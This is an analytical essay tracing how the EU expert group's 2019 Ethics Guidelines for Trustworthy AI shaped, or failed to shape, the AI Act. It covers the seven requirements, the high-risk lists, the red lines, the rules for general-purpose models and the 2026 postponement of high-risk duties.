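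A public consultation on the White Paper ran until 14 June 2020. Grozdanovski and De Cooman analysed answers from 1,216 respondents in *Of Hypothesis and Facts* (2022). Over 37% wanted a new regulatory framework, another 29% thought existing EU law might have gaps, and fewer than 3% considered existing law sufficient. The respondents chose to take part, so they do not represent the European public, but the result weakens Smuha's earlier argument that countless EU laws already applied to AI. Support for the Commission's particular plan was weaker. About 38% agreed with limiting new rules to high-risk systems and 27% disagreed, while many respondents favoured separate rules for each sector in their written answers.

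The Commission held a further consultation on five policy options, which still included a voluntary labelling scheme. The European Parliament asked for a legislative proposal in October 2020, and the Commission presented one on 21 April 2021, two years after the Guidelines.

Two years is not long for EU legislation, and the Commission spent more than half of that time consulting on the law and drafting it. The work on ethics could only have delayed the law between the spring of 2018 and the summer of 2019, and by Smuha's later account, the Commission did not want a new law for most of that period. The charge of ethics washing therefore fits the Commission of 2018 better than it fits the Guidelines. The Commission offered voluntary guidance while resisting calls for law, then changed its mind. Without the expert group it might have offered nothing, and it is hard to see why the law would then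 have come sooner.

### Why the Commission changed course

Smuha gave two answers to this in 2025. In her chapter with Yeung, she notes how soon von der Leyen's pledge followed the Recommendations, but writes that "we will never know" whether they were a catalyst. She is much more confident in the introductory note, which she wrote alone. Three things, she writes there, "led the Commission to change course": the legal gaps the expert group had pointed out, civil society organisations' demands for mandatory obligations, and some companies' wish for legal certainty.

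The first statement is about von der Leyen's pledge, while the second is about the longer path to the White Paper. The group could have had no influence on the pledge and still have helped officials decide what to do about it. But "led" is a causal claim, and the only evidence the note gives for it is the order of events.

Gabriele Mazzini, the official who was lead author of the proposal, likewise told Spence in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act* that the Commission decided to regulate in 2019 and that the White Paper was the first step. He had been examining the legal implications of AI since joining the Commission in 2017. His account agrees with Smuha's that the decision came after the 2018 strategy, and it shows that legal analysis continued inside the Commission while the expert group worked on ethics. It also fits the main finding of Grozdanovski and De Cooman, who argue that the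 proposal rests on a policy strategy the Commission already had and not on what it learned from the consultations.

Mazzini mostly gives market reasons for the Act. In IESE Insight's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, he explains that the Commission wanted one set of rules across the EU so that AI products could circulate freely, people could trust them and businesses would have legal certainty. He told EY that the Act was "born out of the intention to enable innovation in Europe".

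He does not mention the expert group in the conversations with Spence or IESE. The omission may mean little, since he was speaking to investors and business readers and nobody asked him about the group. Still, his explanation does not depend on it. The prospect of several national AI laws gave the Commission the same reason to want a single European law that it had earlier had to want a single ethics text. Smuha also lists the fear of diverging national rules as one of the two main motives for the Act.

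The evidence therefore better supports her more cautious statement. The group's influence is easier to see in the content of the law than in the decision to legislate. Mazzini told Spence that most of the requirements for high-risk systems followed "the latest thinking at the time", and the Guidelines' seven requirements were already available when his colleagues began drafting.

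## How much of the Guidelines became law in the AI Act?

The legislators who passed the AI Act acknowledged the Guidelines mainly in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it but impose no duties. According to recital 7, in the text printed with Smuha's introductory note, the common rules for high-risk systems should "take into account" the Guidelines. In recital 27, the legislators describe all seven requirements and encourage companies, universities, civil society and standards bodies to draw on them for voluntary practices. They call the seven "non-binding ethical principles", although the expert group had called them requirements. Among the articles, which contain the Act's duties, only Article 95 mentions the Guidelines, and it covers voluntary codes of conduct.

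The AI Act's recitals show that the legislators knew the Guidelines and wanted to build on them, but how much of the Guidelines became law depends on what the Act's articles require.

### The seven requirements in the Act

The Act's main duties fall on providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, who use it in their work. Many of the duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or later. The seven requirements compare with the law for these systems as follows.

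| Requirement in the Guidelines | Main provisions of the Act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people can understand, override and stop the system. Article 26: deployers assign competent staff to supervise it. Article 27: some deployers assess its effects on fundamental rights. | Binding |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9: risk management. Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. | Binding |
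| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality, origin and suitability of data. Privacy itself remains a matter for data protection law. | Binding |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13: documentation, logs and instructions for deployers. Article 50: disclosure to people who deal with certain systems, high-risk or not. | Binding |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: checks for bias. Article 16: accessibility for people with disabilities. Article 95: codes of conduct on stakeholder participation. | Partly binding; participation is voluntary |
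| Societal and environmental well-being | Article 95: codes of conduct on environmental sustainability. | Voluntary, with small exceptions |
| Accountability | Article 17: quality management and assigned responsibilities. Articles 85 and 86: complaints and explanations. No general duty to undergo an outside audit. | Partly binding |

The Guidelines' technical requirements were the most fully carried over into the Act. A provider can measure accuracy, keep logs and write instructions, and EU product law already had procedures for checking them. Article 14 is especially close to the Guidelines and even includes the stop button that the group had asked about in its assessment list. This comparison uses the current text of the Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

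Of the Guidelines' requirements, societal and environmental well-being is the least reflected in the Act. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a system that wastes energy or coarsens public debate can still comply. But providers must report serious environmental harm as a "serious incident", and systems meant to influence how people vote are classified as high-risk. The Parliament also added references to democracy and the rule of law, though Smuha and her co-author Karen Yeung call these "little more than rhetorical flourishes".

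In 2023 the Parliament tried to put stakeholder participation into the law, but in the final Act it is only something a code of conduct may promote.

### From every AI system to a list

The group wrote its requirements for all AI systems, while most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside check under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing and migration. The Commission can add uses within those areas, but only the legislators can add an area.

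A provider whose system is on the list can still conclude that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document the reasons and register the system. This exemption does not cover any system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them.

Some narrowing was sensible. The group's own Recommendations asked for stricter rules where the risks were greater, and requiring every spam filter maker to keep technical files would cost a lot and protect almost nobody. But any list of high-risk uses will miss some. Software that ranks prospective tenants for a letting agency affects people in much the same way as software that ranks job applicants, yet it is not in Annex III unless it also evaluates their creditworthiness. Its maker can adopt the high-risk requirements through a code of conduct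 but doesn't have to, just as following the Guidelines was voluntary in 2019.

Smuha and Yeung point out that member states cannot in principle add their own rules where the Act falls short, because it aims at maximum harmonisation. Article 2 makes a partial exception for employment by allowing national rules that are more favourable to workers.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

In 2019, an employer using a tool to rank job applicants could follow the assessment list's suggestions to check its data for bias and consider involving applicants, or it could ignore the list.

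Annex III lists systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. Because ranking applicants means profiling them, the software company cannot opt out of the duties. Once they apply, it will have to identify the risks, examine its training data for bias, and build in a way for a person to override the ranking. It will have to tell employers how accurate the tool is, overall and, when appropriate, for particular groups of people. It must then assess whether the tool complies, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark (the label on toys and electrical goods sold in the EU), register the tool in an EU database, and keep the documents for ten years.

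The employer has its own duties. It must have a recruiter with the necessary competence, training and authority supervise the tool, keep the tool's logs for at least six months if it controls them, and tell applicants that it is using the tool. A rejected applicant can complain to the national authority and, if the decision significantly affects them, ask the employer to explain the tool's role in it.

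This is a large improvement on the assessment list, because an authority can demand the documents and punish a company that has none. But the group also wanted consultation with applicants about the design and an assessment of the tool's effects on fundamental rights. The Act does not require the consultation, and Article 27 requires the assessment only from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, so ordinary private employers are exempt.

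### What became of the red lines

Metzinger and Bergmann wanted to rule out citizen scoring, automated facial recognition, AI passed off as human, and research into autonomous weapons. The Act treats each one differently.

The AI Act bans social scoring by companies as well as governments, but only when the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that happens in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. A city would probably break this rule if it used an AI-generated score to refuse someone a library card over unpaid parking fines. A lender would not break it by scoring people on their repayment history.

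For live facial recognition, the rule is a ban with exceptions. Police may identify people in public places in real time only when this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

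The member state's own law must already allow such use. A judge or independent authority must approve each use beforehand, though in an emergency the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

A police force that scanned everyone entering a railway station as a general precaution would therefore break the law. If it were looking for a particular murder suspect and had approval, it could scan the same crowd for that one face. The Act is stricter than the Guidelines, which left the decision to the force, but the original red line would have forbidden both scans. The Parliament had tried to make the ban unconditional, but the exceptions came back in the final negotiations. Smuha and Yeung fear that the exceptions will encourage governments to install suitable cameras everywhere, which the police could then use for other purposes.

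The AI Act requires disclosure of covert AI. Under Article 50, providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious or the law authorises the system for detecting crime. Pachl asked in 2019 whether consumers had a right to know this, and the Act now gives them that right. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must also mark the output in a machine-readable format. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that the grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026.

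The red line on autonomous weapons did not make it into the Act at all. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the legislators explain in the recitals that public international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. Defence is largely a national matter under the EU treaties, so a law on the internal market was an unlikely place for such a ban.

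The Act also bans practices that were not on Metzinger and Bergmann's list: emotion recognition at work and in schools, the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras, and harmful manipulation, which the group had opposed under its principle of human autonomy. Group members who wanted red lines got more of them from the legislators than from their colleagues. But there is little sign that the legislators were working from that list, and the Parliament added some of these bans only in 2023.

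### Advanced AI

The group never settled whether artificial general intelligence was a realistic concern. The legislators avoided that question by regulating general-purpose AI models, which already existed. These models, such as large language models, can competently perform many different tasks. Their providers must document them, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train them.

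Stricter rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause harm on a large scale to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token, or fragment of text. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

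6 × 10^11 parameters × 1.7 × 10^13 tokens ≈ 10^25 operations

The threshold measures computation, which depends on the size of both the model and its training data. Smuha and Yeung mistakenly describe it as a measure of the data's size, but their main objection still holds. They call the number rather arbitrary because a smaller model can be dangerous and the industry is learning to do more with less computation. The Commission can respond by designating models below the threshold or by changing it.

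Providers of these models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They can do the evaluations themselves and don't need a licence. But since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

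In recital 110, the legislators also mention the danger that people could lose control of models that do not follow human intentions. The group had cut a similar worry about general AI from its main text in 2019. The law went well beyond the Guidelines here, and the Guidelines had little to do with it. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and Smuha explains that the EU added them because of the spread of generative AI, especially after ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

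### Foreign companies and the OECD

In 2019, Smuha took the public comments on the draft as a sign that legal duties should also reach companies outside Europe when their systems affect people there. The Act covers any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers if the system's output is used in the EU, so a German employer cannot avoid the Act by paying an American contractor to rank its applicants in the United States. Foreign providers of high-risk systems must appoint a representative in the EU. Smuha was right, though this was fairly easy to predict because the General Data Protection Regulation already worked in a similar way.

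Smuha also welcomed the spread of the group's ideas through the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD published its own AI principles in May 2019, a month after the Guidelines, and used the same term, "Trustworthy AI". By the time she wrote, 42 countries had adopted them, and the G20, including China and Russia, had endorsed principles drawn from them. She thought this confirmed "the soundness of the framework". But she also reports that several members of the group sat on the OECD's expert group, as did the Commission, so the agreement between the two groups is weak evidence that either is right.

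The OECD helped to spread the term "Trustworthy AI", and the EU later modelled the Act's definition of AI, which helps determine what the law covers, on the OECD's. The EU institutions had each proposed a different definition, and they chose the OECD's as a model to bring the Act into line with other countries. The expert group had published its own definition on the same day as the Guidelines, but the legislators did not choose it.

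### Too weak or too heavy?

Smuha's 2025 chapter with Yeung is much more critical of the Act than her 2019 article was of the Guidelines. Yeung had been one of the 52 members, and she wrote most of the part on enforcement. Smuha and Yeung argue that the Act, as product-safety law, treats AI like toys or lifts and leaves the hardest judgements to the companies it regulates.

The word "acceptable" in Article 9 is their best example. A provider must reduce its system's risks until those that remain are "acceptable", and the provider makes that judgement first. The maker of the ranking tool might accept a small disadvantage for older applicants that the applicants themselves might not. For nearly all Annex III systems, the provider also checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to confirm the result before sale.

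Providers can choose to follow technical standards from European standards bodies, and if they do, the law presumes that they comply. Smuha and Yeung expect these standards to become binding in practice, although large companies tend to dominate the committees that write them, and few of the engineers on those committees know much about human rights. They also doubt that anyone can turn a right such as non-discrimination into a measurable test, because whether someone has violated it depends so much on the circumstances.

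They support their case with evidence from other products. In a study by Larson and Jordan, toy recalls over two years were 9 to 20 times as frequent in the EU, where makers certify their own toys, as in the United States, which requires independent checks. But recalls also depend on how hard the authorities look for faulty toys. In their other example, the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone even though a German certifier had approved its quality system. The certifier was not required to inspect the implants themselves. So outside checks can fail too, and requiring them for AI would help only if the checkers examined the system as well as the paperwork.

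Other critics think the Act demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains of overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's proposal, has also come to think that the finished law regulates too much. Smuha writes that the complaints from both sides "reflect valid concerns", and both can be true. A small software company may spend a great deal on documents that no authority ever reads, which would be of little use to the applicants.

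Smuha and Yeung's criticism is more relevant here, because it also applied to the assessment list. Under the Act, protection still depends partly on the company's honesty, but a company that lies now risks a fine and the withdrawal of its product. The size of that risk will depend on how many systems the authorities investigate.

### The 2026 amendment

The EU postponed most of the high-risk duties before they took effect. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to apply. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

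The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its recitals that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and the system for checking compliance. The delay thus came partly from relying on standards, an approach Smuha and Yeung had criticised. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only gained time. The European Parliament's press release on its vote, *AI Act* (2026), presents the changes as simplification that keeps the law's main provisions.

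The amendment also made the law stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the starting date. Providers of general image generators also break the law if such output is reasonably foreseeable and they have not taken adequate measures to prevent it. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

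The amendment weakened a duty that was already in force. Organisations had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge, and the law states that they need not guarantee any particular level. An unofficial guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is therefore not quite right to say that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

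The delay weakens the claim that voluntary guidance led to binding protection, because it affects the part of the Act that draws most on the Guidelines. The bans, the disclosure rules and the duties on general-purpose models already apply, but the articles on oversight, data, robustness and documentation do not. The Annex III duties will begin more than eight and a half years after the group published its text. Even then, the law will generally cover systems already on the market only if their makers change the design significantly, so a company that sells its ranking tool before the deadline and does not significantly redesign it may avoid the duties for years.

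The requirements have been postponed but not repealed. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require employers to follow the group's 2019 recommendation and have a competent person supervise their ranking tools. Data protection and anti-discrimination law give job applicants some protection in the meantime.
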